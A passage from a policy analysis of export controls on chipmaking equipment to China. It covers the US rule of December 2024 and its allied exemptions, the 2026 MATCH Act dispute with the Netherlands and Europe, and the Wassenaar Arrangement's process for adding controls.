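The one-day gap between announcement and entry into force was also new. In 2023 exporters had received about two months' notice, and Chinese buyers had used that time to take delivery of machines, an opportunity they did not have this time. The government could act quickly at little cost to ASML, which already had staff and procedures for licensing these models.

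Van Gerven reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing "certain countries" to maintain its own hegemony. This protest was fairly easy for a Dutch minister to take because it blamed the United States.

### Threats from Washington and Beijing

By July 2024 the United States was asking for much more than restrictions on ASML's 1980i lithography machine. Bloomberg reported that month that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. The officials told the Dutch and Japanese governments that this was increasingly likely unless they tightened their own controls. ASML's shares fell by more than a tenth on the day of the report.

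The threat was credible because the legal instrument existed and the Bureau had already used a milder version of it on the 1980i. But its timing weakened it, because the allies, according to Bloomberg, saw little reason to change their policies a few months before an American presidential election. At the end of July, Reuters reported that the planned rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If this was accurate, Washington had given up the most threatening part of the plan, or signalled that it would, four months before publishing the rule.

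China was also putting pressure on Japan. In early September, Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. It also reported that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals the car industry needs. All these accounts come from unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of what each government wanted the others to fear than of what it would have done.

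In April 2024 Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced licence requirements for a handful of technologies, including scanning electron microscopes for examining chips and designs for gate-all-around transistors, a newer type in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The requirements took effect in September. The United States aligned with Japan on the microscopes that month, adding a matching entry as part of a wider rule on quantum computers and other items.

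### The American rule of 2 December 2024

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, Washington issued the rule it had been threatening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, setting a threshold that every such product then on the market exceeded.

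Its most far-reaching part was a pair of foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. BIS explained that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying machines made outside the United States, and that these machines still depended on American technology in their design or in the chips inside them.

The first rule covers the most advanced types of equipment when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covers a broader range of less advanced equipment and specially designed parts. It applies when a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List takes part in the sale, or when the goods will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders.

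Both rules put a foreign machine under US jurisdiction if it contains a chip from a factory that relies on American tools, or if specified American technology was used in the machine's design or in the plant that built it. BIS told exporters to presume that any chip came from such a factory, and to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign they must resolve before shipping.

On its own, this would have put nearly every Dutch and Japanese machine under American licensing, but the exemption excluded most of them.

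#### Who is exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exports are largely free of the new licence requirements. They include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. South Korea is not on the list, despite the earlier press report, and neither are Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

The exemption depends on where a machine is exported from and where the exporter has its headquarters. The table shows the result for a machine that contains a chip and is not already under US rules for some other reason.

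| Exporter | Most advanced types, to any buyer in China | Less advanced types, to a Footnote 5 company |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or Japanese company, shipping from home | No US licence | No US licence |
| Dutch or Japanese company, shipping from Malaysia | US licence | US licence for one category only |
| American company, shipping from Malaysia | US licence | US licence |
| South Korean company, shipping from home | US licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | US licence for one category only, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |

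The "one category" is 3B993, a new entry on the American list that includes lithography machines like the 1980i. Under the exemption, ASML could ship from its Dutch factory under Dutch law alone, but American licensing still applied if it shipped a controlled machine from a subsidiary in an unlisted country. This limit addressed a weakness in the allied rules, which did not cover machines a company made abroad.

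The rule was harder on American companies. They had been moving production to Singapore and Malaysia, and because the United States is not one of the 33 countries, they now needed a licence to ship equipment from those factories to a Footnote 5 company. A Japanese competitor did not need one to ship similar equipment from Japan.

BIS anticipated the problem and reviews licence applications for Footnote 5 buyers case by case when a foreign-made product that needs no licence does the same job, unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a stricter policy. Officials can therefore let an American company make a sale that would otherwise go to an exempt competitor. The provision is sensible, but it means the United States can end up loosening its own controls where allied controls have gaps.

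### How the exemption works as an incentive

The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memorandum from a Washington consultancy, describes the exemptions as a push for allied alignment. They work because governments and companies care who issues the licence. Suppose Chinese factories want 100 ASML machines of some type, and American officials would approve 20 of the sales while Dutch officials would approve 60. The American rule applies unless the Dutch government adopts its own control, so adopting one would raise ASML's sales from 20 to 60.

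In this invented example, the United States would have preferred that only 20 machines ship, but 60 is better for it than the 100 that would have shipped without any control, and Dutch customs officers now enforce the rule on machines leaving the Netherlands. The Netherlands faced the same choice over the 1980i. The drawback of this kind of incentive is that the ally aligns in order to keep the power to decide differently.

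The exemption of December 2024 covered 33 countries by name, whereas the 2023 exemption applied only once a country had listed the machine. BIS justified the later exemption by saying that these countries' governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". Few of the 33 had used that authority to put chipmaking equipment on a national list, and most of them make little such equipment.

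The incentive for a country already on the list was therefore the risk that Washington would remove it. No published text set a deadline or a standard for staying on. Countries outside the list had clearer terms, since they could avoid much of the American licensing by adopting equivalent controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites South Korea as a country that might earn an exemption this way.

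The official reason for the exemption doesn't easily explain why South Korea was left out. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and CSIS found that it has the authority to control unlisted chipmaking equipment. A more likely explanation is that the Netherlands and Japan had already used such authority and had more bargaining power, because their machines are harder to replace. The conditional offer has had no visible effect on the list, which has the same 33 names in CustomsMobile's May 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*.

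#### The allied additions of early 2025

Both allies announced plans to tighten their controls again within about two months of the December rule. In mid-January 2025, the Dutch government said that a limited number of additional technologies, including certain measuring and inspection equipment, would need a licence from 1 April. ASML again expected no additional effect on its business. At the end of January, METI proposed adding items to Japan's list, including chipmaking equipment and coolers for quantum computers. These controls took effect in late May.

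The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the exemption was part of a bargain in which the allies would follow with controls of their own. Officials must have drafted lists this technical before December, and the American rule may itself have reflected what the allies had already agreed to do. Obedience to American threats alone also does not explain why the allies' additions were so narrow. They brought the lists of machines closer together but left the larger differences in place.

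### What still did not match in mid-2025

#### Servicing

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how toolmakers, besides delivering machines, help customers plan factories, install and repair equipment, solve production problems and train staff. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 some toolmakers had also developed advanced production methods for Chinese clients under contract.

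From October 2022, Americans needed a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese chip factories. The December 2024 rule added guidance for less obvious cases. If a customer asked an exporter to service a machine that had been altered for more advanced production, or one that might have reached China without the necessary licence, the exporter had to resolve the doubt before doing the work.

The Netherlands and Japan still had no general control on servicing. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Such a decision would have covered only ASML's licences, and because the government does not publish individual licences, outsiders could not tell how far it went.

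The United States had itself widened this gap somewhat. In October 2023, after companies complained that no ally restricted its citizens in the same way, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the control on American staff so that it would not unduly prevent them from working for companies based in closely allied countries. This removed a source of friction with ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it also reduced US leverage over them somewhat.

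#### Spare parts and components

Parts can keep existing machines running or help Chinese toolmakers build new ones. The Dutch and Japanese lists covered some parts for the machines they listed, but an unlisted pump or valve could go to China for either purpose.

The United States controlled both uses, though with gaps. In October 2023 it narrowed its restriction on supplies for Chinese toolmakers to items on its control list, after companies objected that the original wording covered even the most ordinary goods. It also let toolmakers from the United States and allied countries keep having certain less sensitive parts made in China for their own machines, at first until the end of 2025 and later, for most of these parts, until the end of 2026. Chinese suppliers learn something from this work, but an immediate ban would have disrupted the toolmakers' production.

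The Footnote 5 rule could have closed much of the gap in allied controls, because it covers specially designed parts as well as whole machines, and many of the companies newly added to the Entity List were toolmakers. But exports from the Netherlands and Japan were exempt, so Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply those toolmakers from their home countries, subject only to their own governments' control lists.

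#### Named companies

Neither ally publicly matched the December additions to the Entity List. CSIS found that no allied country had put end-user controls like those of the United States on Chinese AI and chip companies. In January 2025, Japan did add Chinese names to its own, much narrower list of foreign buyers.

On the day of the American announcement, ASML said its exports of immersion machines to some of the newly listed factories might be affected if the Dutch government made a similar security assessment. The decision was therefore still up to Dutch officials. They could refuse a licence for a particular factory only if the machine was on the Dutch list, and they would not tell other suppliers that the factory was a concern.

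### Why the allies stopped there

Part of the reason is that neither the Netherlands nor Japan had a close equivalent of the US Entity List, and that every EU member state must agree before EU sanctions can target a company.

But legal limits explain less of the allies' reluctance to restrict servicing than of their reluctance to restrict named companies. The allies could have stretched their powers over weapons of mass destruction to cover servicing, as American officials had, but they did not. CSIS concludes that a lack of authority does not fully explain their reluctance, and leaves open whether weak political will or poor American diplomacy explains the rest.

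Commercial interests were one reason to hold back. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that chip companies in Japan, South Korea and Europe occupy a different part of the industry, have different commercial interests and do not necessarily share the American view of strategic competition. Klever said in September 2024 that she had acted "in a careful and targeted manner" to limit disruption to trade. A ban on servicing would have been costly and broad, because it would have put at risk the income from every machine already in an affected factory. The United States also set an imperfect example. CSIS quotes one observer who complained that Washington was granting licences "like they're candy".

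For Japan, the danger of retaliation was probably at least as important. Holland & Knight (2024) reports that China answered the December rule by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite. Toyota had feared this kind of measure three months earlier. China aimed it at the United States, not the exempt allies, so those allies had a good reason not to adopt the parts of the American policy that named Chinese companies.

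In *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026), the trade economist Robert Rogowsky writes that Dutch officials also grew anxious about the Netherlands being the only EU country openly targeting China, and pressed for a common European approach. He describes a wider European reluctance to be seen as following Washington's lead. A technical list that applies to all destinations is much easier to present as a national decision than a copy of the American list of Chinese companies.

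The exemption may have made it easier for the Netherlands and Japan to stop aligning their controls with Washington's. Once they were on the list of 33, their toolmakers could already ship from home without asking Washington, and further alignment would lose those companies sales and invite Chinese retaliation. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that month that she had to make sure China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". She had largely achieved this for the machines on the allied lists, but she was relying on the exempt governments to restrict service visits, unlisted parts and sales to most of the companies Washington had just named.

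## The dispute over forced alignment, 2025 and 2026

The United States had tightened its chip controls every year since October 2022, and its allies had partly followed, but this pattern broke down after the Netherlands and Japan added controls in spring 2025. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dates the last substantive American update to December 2024. In April 2026, members of Congress tried to restart the process with the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies 150 days to match American equipment controls or face American rules on their own products.

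### Why voluntary alignment slowed

After President Trump took office in January 2025, his officials kept complaining about allied sales. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling" (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). Kessler threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not fall into line, but no major equipment rule followed. According to ChinaTalk, the administration was reluctant to update the controls and even considered loosening them.

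Much of the argument in Washington was about selling AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there case by case. This probably weakened the American case abroad. CSIS had credited the January 2023 understanding largely to Washington's willingness to bear costs first. It was harder to ask ASML and Tokyo Electron to stop selling machines that China might use to make AI chips while an American company was selling China the chips themselves.

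Washington also had more to lose from a new fight with Beijing. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which would have stopped some sales of machines to the subsidiaries of restricted firms. Ten days later China announced wide export controls on rare earths, metals that it refines for most of the world. Makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would have needed case-by-case approval for supplies. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce at the end of October, under which each side suspended its new rule for a year.

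On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order allowing it to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, not chipmaking equipment, so the affair bears only indirectly on equipment controls, but it gave Dutch ministers a recent example of how quickly China could hurt European industry.

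### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, lists five Republicans and five Democrats as original cosponsors, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee that investigated the toolmakers' sales in 2025. Senators introduced a Senate version the same day. According to ChinaTalk, it puts more weight on positive incentives for allies but is the same in substance.

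The table follows the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. The last column gives the dates that would apply if the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

| Days after enactment | What American officials must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start asking allies to adopt matching controls | 31 December 2026 |
| 60 | List the equipment and the factories that the law covers | 1 March 2027 |
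| 90 | Tell Congress which allies have not acted and what incentives might help | 31 March 2027 |
| 150 | Extend US controls to all American equipment on the list; certify that every supplier country has matching controls, or name those that do not | 30 May 2027 |
| 240 | Certify or name countries, if officials have used the one waiver | 28 August 2027 |

#### Which machines

The bill covers equipment and components that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would apply this test in their 60-day review. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designates.

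For some machines, the bill leaves allied governments no choice. It covers every immersion DUV machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the disagreement over the overlay threshold. The Dutch had set theirs at 1.50 nm in 2023, and the Americans had set theirs at 2.4 nm a few weeks later.

The same clause covers all cobalt deposition tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped an entry for such tools in 2023 because it also caught much older machines. Congress would bring back a broader version of a control that the experts had already judged a mistake, and officials could no longer correct it on their own.

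The controls on these machines would be countrywide, so every sale to China would need a licence, which officials would have to refuse under a policy of denial. The only exception would be for existing factories that still belong to companies from outside the countries of concern. A South Korean chipmaker could therefore keep equipping a plant it already runs in China, but could not equip a new one.

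#### Which buyers

The bill applies stricter rules to factories that make advanced chips in a country of concern. It also applies them to any factory with ties to certain companies, whatever the factory makes. This clause names Huawei and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and includes SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT by reference to an earlier law. It also covers every toolmaker headquartered in a country of concern.

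A factory needs only a very loose tie to one of these companies to fall under the ban. It counts if one of them has ever owned or controlled it, or if it belongs to a company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. For such factories, the ban covers chipmaking machines and every other item that US law can reach, including ordinary pumps and valves.

Since 2022 the United States had tried to treat factories for advanced chips differently from factories for older ones. SMIC could still get American equipment for its older plants, and a Dutch official could approve the sale of a 1980i for one of them. The bill would make both sales illegal because the buyer is SMIC.

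#### Servicing

The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. If any supplier country fails to match the controls, officials must require a licence for all servicing at the covered factories and refuse to grant it. This clause applies to companies from every country, including those that matched the controls. It addresses the largest difference that remained between the three countries' rules in mid-2025.

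The bill's definition of countrywide controls also includes servicing. An immersion machine in a Chinese-owned plant that makes older chips could therefore lose servicing too, even if the plant had no ties to the listed companies.

#### If an ally does not act

Officials would have to extend US jurisdiction to the covered equipment and components of each country listed as lacking matching controls. They could do so directly or by restricting the use of essential American components in the machines.

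The direct route relies on powers that Washington already has. The bill covers a foreign product if it contains any controlled American content, or any chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Commentators call this fallback the foreign direct product rule, though the text combines that rule with a de minimis threshold of zero. The December 2024 exemption would no longer protect a country on the list.

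The definition of a supplier country is also broad. It covers any country that makes covered equipment, including components, other than the countries of concern. Germany would probably count because of Zeiss's lenses and mirrors, although no German company makes a complete lithography machine of this kind. Officials could not issue the certificate until every supplier country had acted.

### What an ally would gain by complying

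The earlier American rules gave allies a reason to adopt their own controls, because their officials could then approve sales that American officials might have refused. The MATCH Act would require allies to apply a policy of denial too, so almost no sales would go ahead whether or not they adopted controls.

A government that complied could still administer the ban itself and present it as a national decision. If it later weakened its controls, American officials would have 60 days to reimpose U.S. controls. The bill therefore relies much more on the penalty, and much less on rewards for the ally, than the earlier rules did.

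American officials would still have some room to be lenient. They could accept allied controls that they judge to have "the same practical effect" as those in the bill, so an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government could interpret that standard generously. The bill also sets no separate deadline for the regulations that would punish a listed country.

The waiver is narrower. Officials can use it once, for up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defense and energy agree and the relevant allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They must also report what they have done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime. Oddly, the bill requires this report only when someone requests a waiver, although Chinese buyers would have a reason to order machines from the first of the 150 days, as they did when the Dutch gave two months' notice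 in 2023.

The House text as introduced expires after five years, so the controls would last longer only if Congress renewed them. ChinaTalk describes the law as close to permanent, since no future president could undo the controls alone.

### From committee to the annual defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, twenty days after Baumgartner introduced it. The American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors.

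Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, the measure and two bills on AI chips were due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The administration had not yet taken a public position on the three bills. Senate Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran.

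The bill gained support in November, after press reports that American officials suspected an associate of Nvidia's former chief executive of spying for China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's approval was the last needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills.

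Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, was less sure. He said the MATCH Act was too broad, Congress would have to amend it first, and it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the leaders had agreed to include the bill but not on its wording. On the morning of 8 December 2026, the act was not yet law, and it was uncertain whether the defence bill would include it.

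If the bill did not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the Republicans had lost their majorities in both houses. It could well still pass, since it has cosponsors from both parties. Gallego expected enough support to continue restricting China's access to chip technology.

### Do gaps in the allied rules let China keep advancing?

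Senator Ricketts, a Republican who sponsored the Senate version of the bill, argues that American controls are stricter than allied ones and that allied companies are supplying tools in place of American ones as a result (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that even allies that share the American concern have trouble coordinating, because restrictions work only if everyone moves together and no country wants to be the first to leave the Chinese market (CNAS, 2026). A common deadline with a penalty would solve that problem.

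This explanation fits machine sales better than servicing. A Dutch ban on selling some etching or deposition tool could hand the business to a Japanese competitor, so each government has reason to wait for the other. But ASML does most of the servicing on its own machines, so Nikon could not simply have taken over that work if the Dutch government had stopped it. The Dutch must have had other reasons to hold back, most likely the lost income and the risk of Chinese retaliation. A joint ban would spread the retaliation among the countries without restoring the income.

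There is good evidence for the gap. The 1980i stayed outside the Dutch list until September 2024, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled that year. It is less clear how much a servicing ban would achieve, though supporters expect more from it than from any other part of the bill.

ChinaTalk gives the most detailed account of that question. Toolmakers keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts think that without these staff, the advanced tools in China would stop working within a year. But most of these engineers are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, the engineers could keep repairing the machines for a new employer, probably at a higher salary. The factories would lose the specialists whom ASML sends from abroad for difficult jobs.

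Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser that provides the light in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to show whether these companies could still supply lasers. The House text seems clearer for the covered factories, because it bans every item that US law can cover, which would include a laser with a single chip in its electronics. It is unclear whether officials would enforce this against a Japanese supplier. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might also be able to supply a substitute, and there is a busy trade in unauthorised parts.

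A servicing ban would therefore probably leave Chinese factories with fewer working machines and more spoiled wafers, but not suddenly shut them down. The damage would be greatest in lithography, where China has no domestic machine to use instead.

### The Dutch and European objection

The Dutch government objects to the extraterritorial reach of the Match Act, a US bill, not to export controls as such. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised the matter in Washington in June with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It was the second such visit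 by Dutch ministers in a short time. Before a further trip planned for 9 and 10 December, Sjoerdsma said, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in the dispute, and several ministers raised the US bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on Politico's, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The Dutch had received much less European support for their own restrictions on China in 2023, when hardly any other member state was willing to copy them.

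Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This is doubtful, because the Commission's 2024 white paper had described how a company could avoid one member state's national list by selling through another. If he meant that few controlled lithography machines reach China without a licence, he is probably right, since they are very hard to hide. But the sponsors complain mainly about sales and service visits that Dutch and Japanese law allows, and his answer does not address those.

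In support of the bill, ChinaTalk answers the argument about sovereignty by saying that Washington has tried negotiation for years "to little avail", and that the allies already accept American jurisdiction over some of their companies' machines shipped from other countries. Both points are weaker than they look. The Netherlands has restricted its best immersion machines since 2023, then the older ones, then some inspection equipment, while the United States has itself added little since December 2024. And a government that tolerates American rules on shipments from Malaysia has not agreed to them for shipments from its own territory, a distinction the December 2024 exemption was meant to preserve.

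An earlier American attempt to compel allies failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk points to two differences between that order and the MATCH Act. The act follows years of talks, while the pipeline order came with almost no consultation. European governments also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while sales of chipmaking machines to China matter mainly to a few companies.

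A third difference makes the outcome harder to predict. The most severe penalty the United States could threaten ASML with for defying its rules is to cut the company off from American technology. It could hardly do so without damaging its own supply of chips, because the factories that make America's AI chips depend on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Fines are more plausible, but ASML has so many American suppliers, staff and customers that it would probably obey before being fined, whatever the Dutch government thought.

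### ASML, Japan and China

ASML's main argument, that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, is strongest for etching and deposition tools, which ASML does not make. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese versions of these tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though Chinese companies might not be able to build enough of them quickly. A ban could therefore give Chinese toolmakers a large market that they are almost ready to serve. In lithography they are many years behind, and losing ASML's support might stop China from making advanced chips for some time.

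Estimates of what ASML would lose vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to Darroch, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to dry up under the bill. ASML expects about twice that percentage of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the bank seems to assume that much of the Chinese business would survive.

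Japan has as much at stake as the Netherlands. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon, along with ASML, as primary targets of the bill. Tokyo Electron may have more to lose than Nikon or Canon, since it depends heavily on Chinese customers and sells the kinds of tools that Chinese companies are closest to replacing. Yet the Dutch campaign has been far more visible than anything from the Japanese government. Japan may be quieter because it has more to fear from both the United States and China. In 2024, China made threats over minerals for Japan's car industry. If that is the reason, an American law might suit some Japanese officials, who could tell China that the decision was not theirs.

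In July, when the bill looked likely to become part of the defence bill, China condemned it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The charge has some basis, since Zeiss has also warned of disruption. But China had announced very broad export controls of its own on rare earths nine months earlier, and could use them again in response.

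ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less sharply to an act of Congress than to an action by the president. It cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, in which Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms while the administration was seeking better relations. The president could say that he had no choice, and the Soviet reaction was mild. Trump could say the same to Xi, and a statute would remove chipmaking machines from later trade talks. That explanation would work only if China believed that Trump could not have vetoed the bill or enforced it loosely.

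### Pax Silica

While it was fighting the bill, the Dutch government joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The United States and a group of partners had launched this declaration in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and rely less on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia are also members. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

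Members promise to work together towards these aims. Pax Silica is a political declaration, not a treaty, so a member that does little breaks no law. Joining does not oblige a government to ban particular machines, refuse licences or stop its companies from servicing equipment in China. The Netherlands could therefore sign in June and lobby against matching controls the same month without contradicting itself.

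This makes Pax Silica easy to join but a poor substitute for what the sponsors of the MATCH Act want. Although the Netherlands had signed, the Senate's plans for the defence bill a few weeks later included the Act. The House text does not exempt members of Pax Silica. A supplier country can avoid the American rules only by putting its own controls into force.

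## The same years in the Wassenaar Arrangement

While the United States, the Netherlands and Japan argued over chipmaking equipment, their experts kept meeting experts from 39 other states at the Wassenaar Arrangement in Vienna. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep several important new technologies off the common control list. By the end of 2025, many of the other members had adopted much the same controls in their own laws.

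### From CoCom to a body that includes Russia

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes CoCom as a body of 17 states with no treaty or charter and about 30 staff in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Any member could veto a change to the control lists, so the veto predates Wassenaar. But the communist states CoCom targeted had no vote.

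That purpose disappeared with the Soviet Union. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, and in November CoCom's members decided to replace it. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, before its successor existed, and the members kept applying the old lists nationally. Russia joined the talks in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the first plenary meeting, in April 1996, stopped early because members could not agree on everything, and resumed in July. The new lists applied from 1 November 1996, almost three years after CoCom's members decided to replace it.

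The Arrangement started with 33 members and now has 42, including every EU state except Cyprus. India was the last to join, and China is not a member.

Wassenaar's members need consensus to change the lists, but each decides alone on its own licences. The Arms Control Association notes that, unlike CoCom's members, they cannot block one another's sales. They only have to report to one another, usually every six months, on arms transfers and on certain dual-use sales and refusals outside the group.

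Russia can veto adding a machine to the common list, but the Dutch government can still control the machine's export under Dutch law.

### One proposal, from the experts to national law

A new control goes through three stages:

1. **Technical talks.** Officials from all the members discuss a proposal and its thresholds in the Experts Group during the year. They consider, among other things, whether buyers can get the item from non-members and whether a control could work in practice.
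2. **The plenary.** Representatives of all 42 states normally meet once a year, in December. If one of them objects, the proposal fails and usually has to wait at least another year.
3. **National law.** The Arrangement publishes the new lists, and each government then changes its own rules.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that adding a technology can take up to three years.

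#### A quick case: chip-design software

In December 2021, at the last plenary before Russia invaded Ukraine, Wassenaar members agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. This software turns a description of a circuit's logic into the layout from which manufacturers make photomasks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) calls these transistors key to making chips at 3 nm and below.

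The Bureau gave this item and three others priority because it considered them emerging technologies essential to national security. It published its rule on 15 August 2022, and the software control took effect on 14 October, about ten months after the plenary. That included a two-month delay that the Bureau's technical advisers had asked for. Companies sell design software in modules that work for many kinds of chip, so officials wanted advice on which features were specific to gate-all-around designs.

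The other decisions of December 2021 took about fourteen months to reach American law, according to *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The United States had moved faster after the 2014 plenary. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* on 21 May 2015, less than six months later.

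The European Union takes longer, but its timetable is regular. The European Commission updates the EU's dual-use list once a year to cover changes from all the multilateral export control regimes. It adopts the update in early September, and the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. The Commission adopted the 2024 update on 5 September, and it was published on 7 November (European Commission, 2025). Changes that the regimes made in 2024 took effect on 15 November 2025, more than eleven months after Wassenaar's December plenary. Most of that delay comes from the yearly schedule, because an item agreed in December waits for the next update however urgent it is.

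Japan's economy ministry, METI, writes newly agreed items into the same kind of order and ordinance it used for its own chipmaking controls in 2023.

#### A slow case: intrusion software

In December 2013 the members agreed to restrict exports of systems for monitoring internet traffic and of "intrusion software", which breaks into computers and phones without the user noticing. On 20 May 2015, more than seventeen months later, the American government proposed a rule to carry this out. The next day it published its final rule implementing the decisions of the 2014 plenary, so the later decisions reached American law first.

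Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict the tools and information they exchange to find and fix flaws. In March 2016 the US government changed its position and acknowledged that the members would have to renegotiate the text. The American control on intrusion software did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Poor drafting, not Russia, caused this delay. All the members had agreed to the entry, and the trouble began when one of them tried to turn it into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security could drop its own faulty cobalt entry within about a year, but correcting the Wassenaar text required every other member's consent.

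### What Russia has blocked since 2022

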